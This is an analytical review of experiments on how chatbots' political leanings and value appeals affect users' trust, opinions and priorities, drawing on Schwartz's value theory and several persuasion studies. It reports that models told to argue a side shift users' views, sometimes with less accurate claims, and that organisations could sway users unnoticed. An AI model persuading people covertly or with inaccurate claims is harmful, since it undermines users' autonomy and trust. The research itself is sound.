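These surveys give some reason to doubt that a political manipulation varies only one axis. If liberals rank both self-transcendence and openness higher than conservatives do, a liberal chatbot differs from a conservative one on both of Schwartz's axes. A political experiment would then also cover the conflict between a promotion and a friend, even though no participant faced it.

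The surveys also provide an estimate of how far a political contrast leans towards each axis. In the Italian data, the average correlation with a centre-left vote is 0.06 for the two openness values and −0.12 for the three conservation values, a difference of 0.18. The average for the self-transcendence values is 0.34 higher than for the self-enhancement values. Together, these differences give a direction of about 62° on the circle, where openness is at 0° and self-transcendence at 90°. The three rounds of data collection, analysed separately, give angles between 54° and 79°.

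| Political contrast | Values on the left or liberal side | Values on the right or conservative side | Approximate direction of the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1988 | Self-direction | Tradition | 0° |
| United States, opinions on policy | Self-transcendence values | Conservation values | 45° |
| Italy, 2001 | Mainly universalism and benevolence | Mainly security and power | 62° |
| Contests over the distribution of wealth | Universalism and benevolence | Power and achievement | 90° |
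| The Polish-language study, 2011 | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism and achievement | Tradition, conformity and benevolence | 315° |

Only the Italian angle comes from coefficients. The others are rough placements based on which values separated the two sides. The American angle relies on research that Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen summarise, in which self-transcendence and conservation values predicted economic, racial and cultural conservatism in opposite directions. It also assumes that these two groups of values count equally.

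The objection is correct that such a contrast involves both axes, but an experiment with one contrast yields only one number. By the angle formula, a match at 62° raises trust by 0.47*x* + 0.88*y*, where *x* and *y* are again the effects of a match on the openness and self-transcendence axes. As at 45°, many combinations of *x* and *y* give the same result. If nothing else about the chatbots caused it, a clear gain in trust shows that *x* and *y* are not both zero, but it cannot show whether agreement about helping others contributed to the gain.

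### How the two axes are related in people

Another defence of political experiments would rely on how participants' values correlate. If people who value openness also tended to value helping others, the two axes would largely measure the same thing, and a result on one would be a reasonable guide to the other.

Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, measured how the four groups of values correlate within countries, using 376 samples from 104 countries and three questionnaires. Openness to change has an average correlation of −0.41 with self-transcendence and 0.09 with self-enhancement, but the two would be equal if the axes were independent. Conservation shows the reverse pattern, with correlations of 0.08 with self-transcendence and −0.41 with self-enhancement. Opposite poles correlate negatively, as the theory predicts, at −0.73 for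 openness and conservation and −0.56 for self-transcendence and self-enhancement.

People who lean towards openness thus tend to lean away from self-transcendence. Assuming that scores for the four groups vary equally, these averages imply a correlation of about −0.30 between the two axes, so one axis accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. This correlation is too weak to use either axis as a proxy for the other. Extrapolating from politics would also suggest the wrong sign, because the left combines openness with self-transcendence in the Italian and American data, whereas individuals more often combine openness with self-enhancement.

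Centring pushes correlations in a negative direction, so it could have produced some of this pattern. Rudnev and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with raw scores. Nearly all the correlations became positive, even those between opposite poles, but their rank order stayed similar. Openness to change is closer to self-enhancement than to self-transcendence with both centred and raw scores.

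The strength of the pattern varies with national income. Openness and self-transcendence correlated negatively in nearly every sample (from −0.72 to 0.08), but this correlation and those between the other neighbouring groups were closer to zero in richer countries. National income alone explained up to 40% of the differences between countries in these correlations, and it still mattered after the researchers controlled for schooling and income inequality. In poorer countries, values come close to forming a single line from personal to social focus. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people who worry less about meeting basic needs can pursue a wider range of goals, which makes value systems more complex.

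They also cite earlier research that grouped Europeans by their full set of value priorities. About 80% belonged to groups that ranged from a personal to a social focus. The other 20% gave high importance to both openness and self-transcendence, the combination that separates left from right in Italy. This last group was more common in richer countries, and the researchers found nobody who belonged to it in some poorer countries.

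Many participants will therefore agree with a politically liberal chatbot on one axis and disagree with it on the other. An experimenter who records only whether a participant's party matches the chatbot's politics would miss the disagreement.

### What a political label adds

Knowing exactly which values go with each party would still not explain everything participants respond to when a chatbot sounds liberal or conservative. In the Italian sample, values alone accounted for 16.8% of the variation in the vote, using a measure that approximates explained variance. Much of the rest may reflect factors other than basic values, such as party loyalty or familiarity with a candidate.

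A liberal or conservative label partly adds a set of known positions on issues. In *Basic Personal Values, Core Political Values, and Voting*, Schwartz, Caprara and Vecchione (2010) surveyed 1,699 Italians before the 2006 national election and 1,030 after it. They distinguished basic values from political values, which concern how a country should be run and include views on law and order, equality and free enterprise. Basic values explained between 22% and 53% of the variation in each of eight political values. They also predicted the vote, but only through the political values. On this account, two people with different goals would vote alike if they reached the same political values. When a chatbot argues for lower taxes, participants see its political position but have to guess the goals behind it. They may trust it because they agree about taxes, even if they don't share its priorities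 between success and friendship.

Belonging to a side also changes people's political values. In *Voting and values*, Vecchione, Caprara and colleagues followed Italian voters through the same election and found that their choice of party influenced their later political values but not their basic values. So some of a participant's agreement with a chatbot on political questions may come from party loyalty. For example, a voter who adopts a party's view on immigration might like a chatbot more if it expresses that view, even though the voter's wider goals in life have not changed.

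A label also creates expectations about the speaker. In Caprara and colleagues' study of the 2001 election, participants who rated the personalities of the two coalition leaders saw the centre-left leader as friendlier and more open, and the centre-right leader as more energetic and conscientious. In a separate study, *The personalization of politics*, Caprara, Schwartz and colleagues asked 1,164 people about their own traits and values and those of a coalition leader. People simplified their judgements of politicians instead of using the full set of five traits and ten values. If users judge chatbots in the same way, a few liberal opinions could lead them to expect a warm adviser and a few conservative ones a disciplined adviser, whatever the chatbot's instructions specify about warmth or discipline. This is still uncertain, because both studies concern human politicians.

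A simple way to include these influences is to add a term *p* for the effect of sharing a political side, apart from any shared basic values. With the Italian weights, the effect of a political match becomes:

*gain in trust = 0.47x + 0.88y + p*

Even a large effect could occur with *x* and *y* both at zero. Measuring participants' values more carefully would not fully solve this problem, because parties differ in ways that no values questionnaire covers.

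### Openness against conservation without the politics

An experimenter could avoid much of this problem by varying openness and conservation directly. One chatbot might encourage users to try an unfamiliar holiday destination, question a rule at work or learn a skill for its own sake. The other might recommend a familiar destination, the established procedure or a family custom. This contrast lies at 0° by construction and measures *x* alone, and if the topics have no political associations, *p* should be close to zero. Because it is also one of Schwartz's two axes, researchers know more exactly what they are varying than when they instruct a chatbot to be conservative.

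But this contrast also leaves out universalism, the value with the strongest relation to the vote in Italy and the only one that connects economic and cultural positions on the left across Europe. It replaces universalism with self-direction and stimulation, whose correlations with the Italian vote were only 0.08 and 0.03. Both contrasts include security, conformity and tradition on the conservative side, but set these against different values. Finding no match effect for openness and conservation would therefore give little reason to doubt a political match effect, which might come from universalism or from party loyalty. A clear effect for openness and conservation also wouldn't show that political matches work through values.

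Running both contrasts with comparable participants is more informative. Suppose a political match raises trust by 0.42 points and an openness match raises it by 0.3. With the Italian weights, openness accounts for 0.47 × 0.3, or about 0.14 points of the political effect. The other 0.28 points come from the self-transcendence axis, the party label or both. To separate these two sources, the experimenter also needs a contrast between self-transcendence and self-enhancement that avoids politics, such as the choice between the friend and the promotion. Like the angle formula, this calculation assumes that the effects are additive, and the weights would have to come from the country where the experiment takes place.

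Removing the political cue may be harder than removing party names. Caprara and colleagues observe that politicians who talk about family values are appealing to tradition and security, so a chatbot that praises family customs could sound conservative even in a conversation about holidays. Experimenters can check by asking participants afterwards how they think the chatbot would vote. If most liberals and most conservatives confidently give the same answer, the contrast still contains a party cue.

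## What experiments that vary only political leaning have shown

Most experiments with politically slanted AI measure persuasion. None of the chatbot experiments described below gave participants a values questionnaire. When their authors write that a chatbot agreed with a participant's values, they mean it argued for what the participant's party or political camp usually supports.

### Opinions and budgets in the United States

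In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the conservative chatbot mostly had larger effects than the liberal one. Each participant discussed one policy that conservatives tend to support (covenant marriage or a unilateral foreign policy) and one that liberals tend to support (multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife-protection law). The table converts the published coefficients into odds ratios, where 2 means that the odds of a more conservative shift were twice as high as with the neutral chatbot.

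| Policy | Chatbot | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually supported by conservatives | Liberal | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Usually supported by conservatives | Conservative | 2.66 | 1.21 (not significant) |
| Usually supported by liberals | Liberal | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.22 (not significant) |
| Usually supported by liberals | Conservative | 4.22 | 4.14 |

Whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics made almost no difference. The liberal chatbot reduced support for conservative policies about equally among Republicans and Democrats, and the conservative chatbot did the same to support for liberal policies. The parties differ clearly only in the second row, where the conservative chatbot moved the Democrats but not the Republicans. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the Republicans already agreed too strongly to move further. The experiment had about 50 people for each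 combination of party and chatbot, so it could have missed a moderate effect of shared politics. Still, the results don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that people shifted even more when the chatbot shared their leaning.

In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a first budget, discussed the chatbot's feedback and submitted a final one. Between their first and final budgets, Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 9.0) and welfare by 2.7, and gave 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and added 5.0 to education and 3.4 to welfare. In comparisons with the neutral chatbot, 12 of 16 differences were statistically significant.

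People used the chatbot differently in the two tasks, but the slanted chatbots changed both their policy opinions and their budgets. In the policy task, four in five opened by asking what the policy was, and only about 6% wanted the chatbot's opinion. In the budget task, 48% asked what it thought of their allocation. About 54% of the participants with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but they shifted about as much as the others. Fisher and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

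The political instruction also changed the chatbots' language in the budget conversations. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the conversations and checked 5% of the labels by hand. All three chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques but framed the budget differently. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative one referred more often to security, defence and safety, and the liberal one to fairness, equality and economics. In Schwartz's terms, these frames correspond mainly to security and universalism, the two values that separated Italian voters most sharply. A political instruction therefore seems to have produced a diagonal contrast in the chatbots' language as well. The researchers did not test whether the frames caused the shifts.

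Fisher and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits, including that they studied American party affiliations, used one model and one set of instructions, recruited a non-representative sample online and measured effects only straight after the conversation. The evidence for an effect on political decisions is good, but the introduction goes further by presenting the work as showing how biased models shape "human decisions and values". The experiment measured opinions on four policies and one budget. A Democrat who moved money from schools to veterans may have changed their mind about what a city needs without caring less about equality.

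A slanted AI can also influence people by suggesting text as they write. Jakesch and colleagues began this line of work with *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (2023), in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society while an assistant suggested text that favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) found the same effect in two autocomplete experiments on societal issues, with 2,582 people in total. Fisher and colleagues describe earlier results on autocomplete as mixed, so the effect may depend on the task.

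The question about social media is useful because neither American party is identified with an answer to it. The result suggests that an AI system can change people's opinions without resembling a party, so party loyalty probably doesn't explain the whole persuasion effect. But an assistant that praises social media and one that criticises it may rank security, achievement and benevolence the same way, so the experiment shows the influence of an assistant's opinion and leaves open whether its values also have an influence.

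### A model's average leaning and its arguments

Fisher and colleagues told their chatbots which side to take on each topic. Models also have political leanings without such instructions, but a single label describes those leanings poorly. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models questions that American legislators, Supreme Court justices or voters had already answered. On 46 policy questions from a large survey of voters, every model they scored was on the Democratic side on average, but the averages hid strong positions in both directions. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

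Across all models and issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The liberal lean was clearest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

How liberal the models looked also depended on the comparison group. Compared with members of Congress, they looked moderate on the main dimension of voting but liberal on a second dimension, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights. If a researcher picks a "liberal" and a "conservative" model by their averages, the "liberal" one could therefore be the more conservative of the two on the topic that participants discuss. Even leaving aside non-political values, the label covers more than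 one dimension of politics.

Aldahoul and colleagues avoided this problem in their persuasion experiment by choosing models based on the models' positions on each topic. They recruited 1,523 Americans, who considered one proposal each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, a participant talked to a model that leaned conservative on it, one that leaned liberal on it or one that presented both sides, or had no conversation. The researchers instructed some of the conservative and liberal models to argue their side, and others only to stay on the topic and otherwise behave naturally. After three minutes, participants stated whether they supported or opposed the proposal. Because participants could be in a different condition for each topic, the experiment produced 6,072 observations.

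Across all the slanted conversations, models moved people towards their side by an average of 3.5 percentage points (odds ratio 1.48). Models instructed to argue produced all of this effect, shifting people by 10.6 points more than the same models did without the instruction. Models that behaved naturally had an estimated effect of −0.2 points (95% interval for the odds ratio 0.82 to 1.17). The researchers had decided in advance that an odds ratio of about 1.56 was the smallest that mattered, so this result is evidence that any effect is small, not just a failure to detect one. They compare the 3.5 points with campaign advertising, which moved vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points in one large collection of experiments, but acknowledge that voting and agreeing with a proposal are different outcomes.

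This result affects how far other experiments can support claims about "biased AI". Fisher and colleagues justify their work partly by pointing to the biases that models already have, but they gave their chatbots explicit instructions on each topic. Their findings are therefore closest to Aldahoul and colleagues' results for models told to argue, and are weaker evidence about what happens when a model expresses its ordinary leaning.

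The two teams also got different results from neutral chatbots. Fisher's neutral chatbot moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction on the policies that liberals favour, whereas talking to Aldahoul's balanced model had about the same effect as not talking to one (odds ratio 1.03). The topics may explain the difference. Most Americans already have a view on gun control, but few have one on the Lacey Act, and a plain description of an unfamiliar law may be enough to create an opinion.

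The size of the effect also seems to vary by political topic. The odds ratio was 1.68 for taxes, about 1.45 for both gun control and immigration, and 1.23 for policing, where the effect was not statistically significant. These comparisons were exploratory and covered only four topics, so the differences may be noise. Even so, researchers who had tested only policing might have concluded that slanted models don't persuade people.

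Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology as a pattern in the positions it expresses under particular prompts, and they make no claim about beliefs inside the model. They also leave open how long the effect lasts. They are bolder about the consequences, warning that any organisation with a cheap or popular model can influence its users without the users noticing. Their data support that warning for an organisation that instructs its model to argue a side, but not for one that leaves the model's existing leaning in place.

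### Backfire under value mismatch

A chatbot that argues against someone's values might push the person further in the opposite direction, which psychologists call a backfire effect. Large replications have found that factual corrections rarely backfire, but Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, argue that appeals to opposing values may backfire more often.

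In one experiment, 336 American adults rated their support for defence spending on an eight-point scale before and after a conversation of at least six exchanges with a chatbot. The average rating fell by 0.44 points among those whose chatbot argued for lower spending, rose by 0.18 among those whose chatbot argued for higher spending and fell by 0.25 among those whose chatbot was neutral. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one arguing for higher spending had a significant effect but the one arguing for lower spending did not (p = 0.41), although the paper's summary of findings states that both did.

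Participants also rated five other kinds of public spending, including national security, and the chatbots had no detectable effect on those ratings. If the conversations had changed how much people valued security, their ratings of national security spending would probably have moved along with their ratings of defence. A more cautious interpretation is that people changed their minds only about defence spending.

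As evidence of the backfire effect, Wise and colleagues cite conservatives who heard arguments for cuts and liberals who heard arguments for increases. They count 12 of 35 conservatives and 32 of 62 liberals as cases of backfire. The table compares these groups with people of the same politics who talked to the neutral chatbot.

| Participants | Chatbot | Raised their rating | Lowered it | Left it unchanged |
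|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 conservatives | Neutral | 9 | 6 | 20 |
| 35 conservatives | Argued for lower spending | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| 68 liberals | Neutral | 9 | 9 | 50 |
| 62 liberals | Argued for higher spending | 23 | 7 | 32 |

To show that a chatbot backfires, a researcher has to find that more people moved away from its position than would have done so anyway. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their rating after hearing arguments for cuts, compared with 9 of 35 after a neutral conversation, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Among liberals, 11% lowered their rating after hearing arguments for higher spending, fewer than the 13% who did so after a neutral conversation. The paper counts 32 liberals as cases of backfire, but they left their rating unchanged, as did most liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot.

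Many of these 32 liberals clearly resisted the chatbot, arguing heatedly with it. Some may also have become more opposed to defence spending than their ratings could show, because 46 of the 62 liberals started at 3 or below and the lowest possible rating was 1. But 23 of the 62 moved their ratings towards the opposing chatbot's position, about three times as many as moved away from it and a far larger share than in the neutral group.

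Wise and colleagues also use participants' written explanations as evidence, some of which became more emphatic after the conversation. These are hard to interpret without a consistent rule for what counts as backfire. The paper reports no cases of backfire among conservatives who used the neutral chatbot, yet it presents one of those conservatives as an example of it.

It is also doubtful that the experiment created a value mismatch. The paper describes the chatbots' frames as pacifist or fiscally conservative, but the published instructions told both persuasive chatbots to use fiscal conservatism. One was told to encourage lower spending and smaller deficits, and the other to support essential spending and avoid excessive cuts. The conservatives who resisted therefore got a fiscally conservative argument for a conclusion that their political camp usually rejects. In the terms of Park and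 colleagues' experiment on everyday dilemmas, the chatbot may have matched these participants in its reasons but conflicted with them in its recommendation. Wise and colleagues inferred participants' values from how liberal or conservative they said they were, so the data can't show whether participants reacted to the reasons or the recommendation.

Even if this experiment showed a clear backfire effect, it would show it for only one issue, on which liberals and conservatives have long-standing positions. People may defend an established view of the military budget more stubbornly than a view they have just formed about multifamily housing. Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory, list its single policy area and single focal value among its limits, and suggest that later work use validated measures of values. Elsewhere they claim more than a single issue can support, writing that value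 alignment "reliably persuades" and that misalignment may reliably produce backfire.

The other American experiments provide little evidence of backfire. In Fisher and colleagues' study, Democrats moved towards the conservative chatbot and Republicans towards the liberal one, at least on the policies where their views had room to shift. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved about 6 percentage points less when a model argued against their own party. They had predicted no such difference, and their pilot had pointed in the opposite direction, so they ask for a replication before anyone treats the result as established. If the result holds, a political mismatch weakens persuasion without reversing it.

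### Hundreds of political issues

The best evidence that political persuasion does not depend on a few well-chosen topics comes from Britain. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a 0–100 scale, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

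The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, and it was 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the model's position. On average, then, opposing arguments bring people closer to the position argued for, over a range of issues far wider than defence spending. The larger figure does not show that disagreement makes persuasion easier, because those people had more room to move. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

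The first experiment began with ten positions from polls by YouGov, a British polling company. For the rest, the researchers collected all 611 issue topics on YouGov's website and had GPT-4o remove those that were irrelevant to current British politics, too specific to Britain or about named individuals. They then listed 15 main areas of British political debate, such as healthcare and immigration. GPT-4o divided each into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative positions on each sub-topic. After a final check by hand, 697 positions remained in addition to the original ten.

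Testing 707 issues addresses a weakness of the smaller experiments, whose results can depend heavily on which issues they use. Suppose the true effect averages 9 points but varies between issues with a standard deviation of 4. A study of one issue could then easily find an effect of 3 points or 15. If the issues are a fair sample of political debate, using 707 of them reduces this source of error in the average to 4/√707, or about 0.15 points. The effect on any particular new issue would still be uncertain by about 4 points.

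Hackenburg and colleagues balanced liberal and conservative positions so that their results would not depend on one political side. Their main results therefore average over political leaning and describe how persuasive a model is whichever side it takes. The 707 issues must involve many different values, perhaps including some from both of Schwartz's axes. A position on inheritance tax, for instance, can involve universalism and power. But nobody classified the issues by the values at stake, so the average can't show whether persuasion works better for some values than for others.

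Two of their secondary results come closer to testing value match. One of the eight strategies they gave the models was moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of the audience's own core moral values. It worked significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. In other comparisons, the researchers gave models information about the participant, in some cases including ideology and party affiliation, or trained them on such information. This personalisation added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point.

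The two results are evidence against the simple assumption that an AI system persuades people mainly by appealing to their values. They do not show that shared values are unimportant, because the researchers did not measure participants' values. A model that had to appeal to someone's core values often had to guess them, and a poor guess could make the appeal worse than no appeal at all.

Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, with an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the more persuasive of two versions of GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. If much of the effect comes from the quantity of apparent evidence, that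 would help to explain why Fisher's chatbots moved Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts. It would also mean that a large persuasive effect may be weak evidence of how people respond to a system's values.

A general claim about a persuasion strategy needs to be tested on a sample of models as well as a sample of issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that persuasion was robust across the issues and positions it tested, but that the effect of instructing chatbots to use information depended on the model. In its first study, chatbots argued in favour of immigration or against the minimum wage, and the researchers took the wording of that instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues.

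Experiments can also measure what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) links each of eight British issues to a real petition and the organisation behind it, which tests whether persuasion extends beyond questionnaire ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues cover more issues but do not test this. They paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would keep up a long, fact-heavy political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

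*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants on politics, health messages, propaganda and a quiz. It found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (a standardised difference of 0.02). But results varied a great deal, and about three quarters of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The subject, the model and the form of the conversation together accounted for most of these differences, although none of the three was significant alone. That joint result is fragile because it rests on only 12 estimates, as Hölbling and colleagues partly concede. The meta-analysis also measured AI persuasion only relative to human persuasion, so it can't show whether AI is more persuasive in politics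 than in health.

Hackenburg and colleagues' issue list and data are public, which would allow a more direct test within politics. Other researchers could rate each side of every issue for the values it appeals to, and check whether the size of the persuasive effect varies with those ratings. That might show, for example, whether models are more persuasive when arguing for equality than for security. It could not show what happens when someone has to choose between a friend's birthday and preparing for a presentation, because the list contains only matters of public debate.

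## Experiments that involve both value axes

Two experiments from 2026 used dilemmas from private life and measured values on both of Schwartz's axes. Park and colleagues, whose dilemmas include the friend's birthday and the work presentation, varied how well an AI advisor matched each participant's values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave their chatbots no values to promote and measured whether participants' priorities changed after a conversation.

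### Three advisors with different kinds of match

In each dilemma, Park and colleagues treated the option that serves the participant's higher-ranked value as the one the participant favoured. They acknowledge that a participant might not choose it.

The three advisors appeared as bots named Blue, Green and Pink. The fully matched advisor shared the participant's favoured decision and the value behind it. The decision-matched advisor shared only the decision, and the reason-matched advisor shared only the value and recommended the other option. Each bot kept the same role through all eight dilemmas, so participants could form an impression of it.

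The researchers selected the dilemmas from a pool of 200, keeping only those in which values from opposite poles of an axis clearly conflict. On the self-transcendence axis, two dilemmas set universalism against achievement and two set benevolence against achievement. On the openness axis, two dilemmas set self-direction against conformity. In one, a painter's parents want them to get a conventional job, and in the other, an employee's boss insists on paying for dinner. Two more set self-direction against security. In one, a fitness instructor is under pressure to follow a trend, and in the other, a finance manager who has a family is offered an art residency.

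After reading the three replies to a dilemma, participants chose which advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They chose the reason-matched advisor in 40% of cases, the fully matched one in 31% and the decision-matched one in 29%. The reason-matched advisor led the fully matched one by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 13.7) and the decision-matched one by 10.1 points (3.9 to 16.2).

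Earlier research found that people favour AI responses that agree with them. Park and colleagues suggest that people also ask for advice to hear an alternative, and may welcome one that appeals to what they already care about. They add that they can't confirm this, because they recorded which advisor people chose but not how they thought about the decision.

The percentages also fit a simpler explanation, in which participants ignored the advisors' reasons. Two of the three advisors recommended the favoured decision, and together they received 60% of the choices. If participants had looked only at the recommended option, preferred the favoured decision 60% of the time and split those choices evenly between its two advisors, they would have chosen the fully matched, decision-matched and reason-matched advisors in 30%, 30% and 40% of cases. The actual results were almost exactly the same. On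 this explanation, the reason-matched advisor was chosen most often because no other advisor recommended its option.

A fourth advisor would help to decide between the explanations. For each dilemma, the researchers had prepared a reply that recommends the other option for the other value's reasons, such as staying at home because the presentation is a test of competence, but participants never saw it. If half of the reason-matched advisor's choices had gone to this fourth advisor instead, that would suggest that people cared only about the recommendation. If very few had, the matching reasons must have mattered, at least when the advice went against the favoured decision.

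The comparison between the fully matched and decision-matched advisors does isolate the effect of reasons, since both recommend the same option. The difference was only 1.9 points (p = 0.54), but this was a weak test because many participants may have noticed little difference between the two advisors. Before the main experiment, 42 annotators who did not know the intended labels identified the recommended option in 98% of cases and the value behind it in 94%. However, when they compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 on average, on a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different).

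### Who the reason-matched advisor was for

Park and colleagues report that participants preferred the reason-matched advisor more strongly in the self-transcendence dilemmas than in the openness dilemmas, but they give no figures for either axis. Every participant answered four dilemmas on each axis, so the overall 40% is the average of the shares on the two axes. If participants had no preference in the openness dilemmas and chose each advisor a third of the time, the reason-matched advisor's share in the self-transcendence dilemmas would be about 47%, and the main finding would hold only for conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. If its share was 38% in the openness dilemmas, it would be 42% in the self-transcendence dilemmas, and the finding would hold for both kinds of conflict.

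The participants' own values make the self-transcendence result hard to interpret. Of the 121 participants, 107 (88%) prioritised self-transcendence over self-enhancement. Since the advisors' roles depended on these priorities, the reason-matched advisor nearly always recommended the self-interested option and gave caring reasons for it. The table shows its advice to someone who ranks universalism and benevolence above achievement.

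| Dilemma | What the reason-matched advisor recommends | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| A better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics | Take the job | From inside the company, you can press for better conduct |
| A career-making feature on a band whose singer faces credible allegations | Write it | A careful, informed account serves the public and accountability |
| A best friend's 30th birthday or preparing for a presentation | Stay at home and prepare | Caring for a friend means being able to give real attention, not turning up exhausted |
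| An unpaid performance at a friend's fundraiser | Charge a fee | Honesty protects the friendship from resentment |

In these four dilemmas, an advisor that shares someone's reasons but not their decision is therefore almost equivalent to one that offers a caring reason to put oneself first. Participants may have liked it for reasons other than a general taste for alternative views. It may have given them permission to do what they secretly wanted. They may also have found the self-interested option more sensible in these particular stories, since the person with the birthday invitation is burned out and behind with work, and the pianist's friend pays her other performers.

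To test whether people prefer the reason-matched advisor because it gives them an excuse for self-interest, researchers would need many participants who rank achievement above benevolence. The advisor recommends that these participants go to the party because going shows composure and builds a reputation. If they also preferred this advisor, an excuse for self-interest could not explain its appeal. At most 14 people in the sample gave self-enhancement the higher priority, too few for a useful comparison.

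The openness dilemmas are better balanced. Only 42 participants (35%) ranked openness to change above conservation, but this figure exaggerates the imbalance because openness includes stimulation, which participants gave a low priority and none of the eight dilemmas used. The dilemmas used self-direction, which participants on average ranked above conformity and about level with security. The reason-matched advisor therefore recommended the independent option to some participants and the conventional option to others. If everyone found the art residency more attractive than the office job, the advisor's share would rise in one group and fall in the other.

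The weaker preference in these dilemmas might then mean that a liking for self-interested options produced much of the overall result. But measurement error could also explain it. Many participants' scores for self-direction and security must have been close, and with two questionnaire items per value, one careless answer could reverse the ranking and swap the advisors' roles. On the other axis, benevolence averaged 1.4 points above achievement on the six-point scale, so small errors rarely mattered. It may also be that a value match has different effects on the two axes. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by publishing the results for each axis separately and repeating the analysis for participants with clear priorities.

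### From asking an advisor to letting it act

In the last part of the experiment, participants considered the same advisors for six new tasks, including apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 between charities and screening job applicants. For each task they chose which advisor, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice and decided whether to write the reply themselves or have an advisor draft it. They did not see what the advisors would say.

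The reason-matched advisor no longer led. The gap between it and the fully matched advisor shifted by 12.9 percentage points in the latter's favour (95% interval 5.0 to 20.6). The published differences imply that when participants chose an advisor, they chose the fully matched one about 37% of the time, the decision-matched one 32% and the reason-matched one 31%. None of the differences between these three shares is statistically significant.

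Park and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to an advisor's likely decisions when they consider handing over a task. That is plausible, but the nearly even split could also come from participants who had forgotten which bot was which, although they could open a recap. The researchers acknowledge that the two parts differed in the tasks and in what participants could see, as well as in how much control the AI had.

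The results on refusing help are clearer. Participants chose no advisor 12% of the time when they could consult one, 27% when the advisor would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so differences between tasks cannot explain the rise from 12% to 38%. All three advisors matched the participant's values in at least one respect, so such a match was often not enough to make people delegate.

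Participants with stronger priorities, measured as the average difference between their scores for the two conflicting values, were more likely to decline a draft. The third with the weakest priorities declined 16% of the time, and the third with the strongest declined 41% of the time. An advisor can match the values of people with strong priorities most reliably, so the finding counts against a simple rule that a better match makes people more willing to use AI. However, the finding is exploratory and combines both axes. The widest gaps in this sample were between concern for others and achievement, so strong priorities may often have meant strong concern for others.

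### Conversations that shift priorities towards personal focus

Rahman and colleagues instead asked whether talking through a dilemma with a chatbot changes what people consider important even when the chatbot does not take a side. Their experiment therefore has no liberal or conservative chatbot and no matched or mismatched advisor.

In a preregistered study, 200 American adults each advised strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit. For each dilemma, they wrote at least 30 words and then completed a different third of a 57-item portrait questionnaire. No one used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 to each. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

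The researchers gave all three chatbots the same instructions, which described the chatbot as a thinking partner. The instructions named no values and barred the chatbot from advocating for any, recommending an action or settling the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same request for the main things to consider. Participants then wrote freely until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed.

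The main outcome was the difference between personal and social focus. With *O* for openness to change, *E* for self-enhancement, *C* for conservation and *T* for self-transcendence, all centred, the score was:

*personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2*

The weights reflect the number of items in each group. A score above zero means a participant gives more weight to personal than to social focus. All four groups started below zero, and the three chatbot groups rose above zero straight after the conversation. Compared with the control group, the score increased by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini on a six-point rating scale (standardised effects of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on each increase is about 0.26 points, so the differences between the three chatbots are too small to rank them reliably. Rahman and colleagues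 note that the effects are similar in size to those of experiments that deliberately target named values.

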